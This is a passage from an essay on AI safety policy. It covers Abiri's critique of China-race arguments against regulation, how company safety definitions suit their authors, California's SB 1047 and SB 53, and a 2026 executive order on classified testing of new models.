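Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, makes a similar accusation about AI. Governments and companies present regulation as the danger, saying that safety rules would let China win. Abiri argues that this idea survives because companies prefer freedom to accountability and politicians prefer simple stories. As evidence against it, he cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. If a lead disappears that quickly, giving up safety rules brings little advantage even in the competition with China.

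That is a strong argument against the policy but a weaker one about motives. OpenAI did warn the government about China while asking for light regulation, but it may have believed the warning even though it was convenient. Convenience alone doesn't discredit a definition of safety, because nearly all definitions suit the people who propose them, including those who want more rules. Anthropic favours a definition under which careful frontier developers are part of the solution. Microsoft wants mandatory tests for frontier-defining models, and other companies currently build the strongest ones. Asawa and Gonzalez, who are academics, propose permanent funding for research institutions.

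Two California bills show that lawmakers can keep the same definition of "unsafe" and still change the remedy. State senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, and SB 53. Both used the catastrophic meaning of "unsafe". SB 1047 would have forbidden the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut a model down completely. SB 53 mostly requires developers to publish and report information. The definition barely changed in a year, but the remedy became much weaker because the first one couldn't get past the governor.

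The Trump administration entered 2026 committed to light regulation, and its officials had spent the previous year attacking safety rules as censorship. Then Anthropic's Mythos found serious flaws in every major operating system, and within two months Trump had signed an order that set up classified tests of new models. BGR suggests that David Sacks had helped to delay the order. If the administration had chosen its definition of "unsafe" only to suit the remedy it already wanted, it wouldn't have signed the order. Mythos gave officials a danger they could test for themselves, but no comparable demonstration has yet forced them to act on the concern that a few companies make the decisions.
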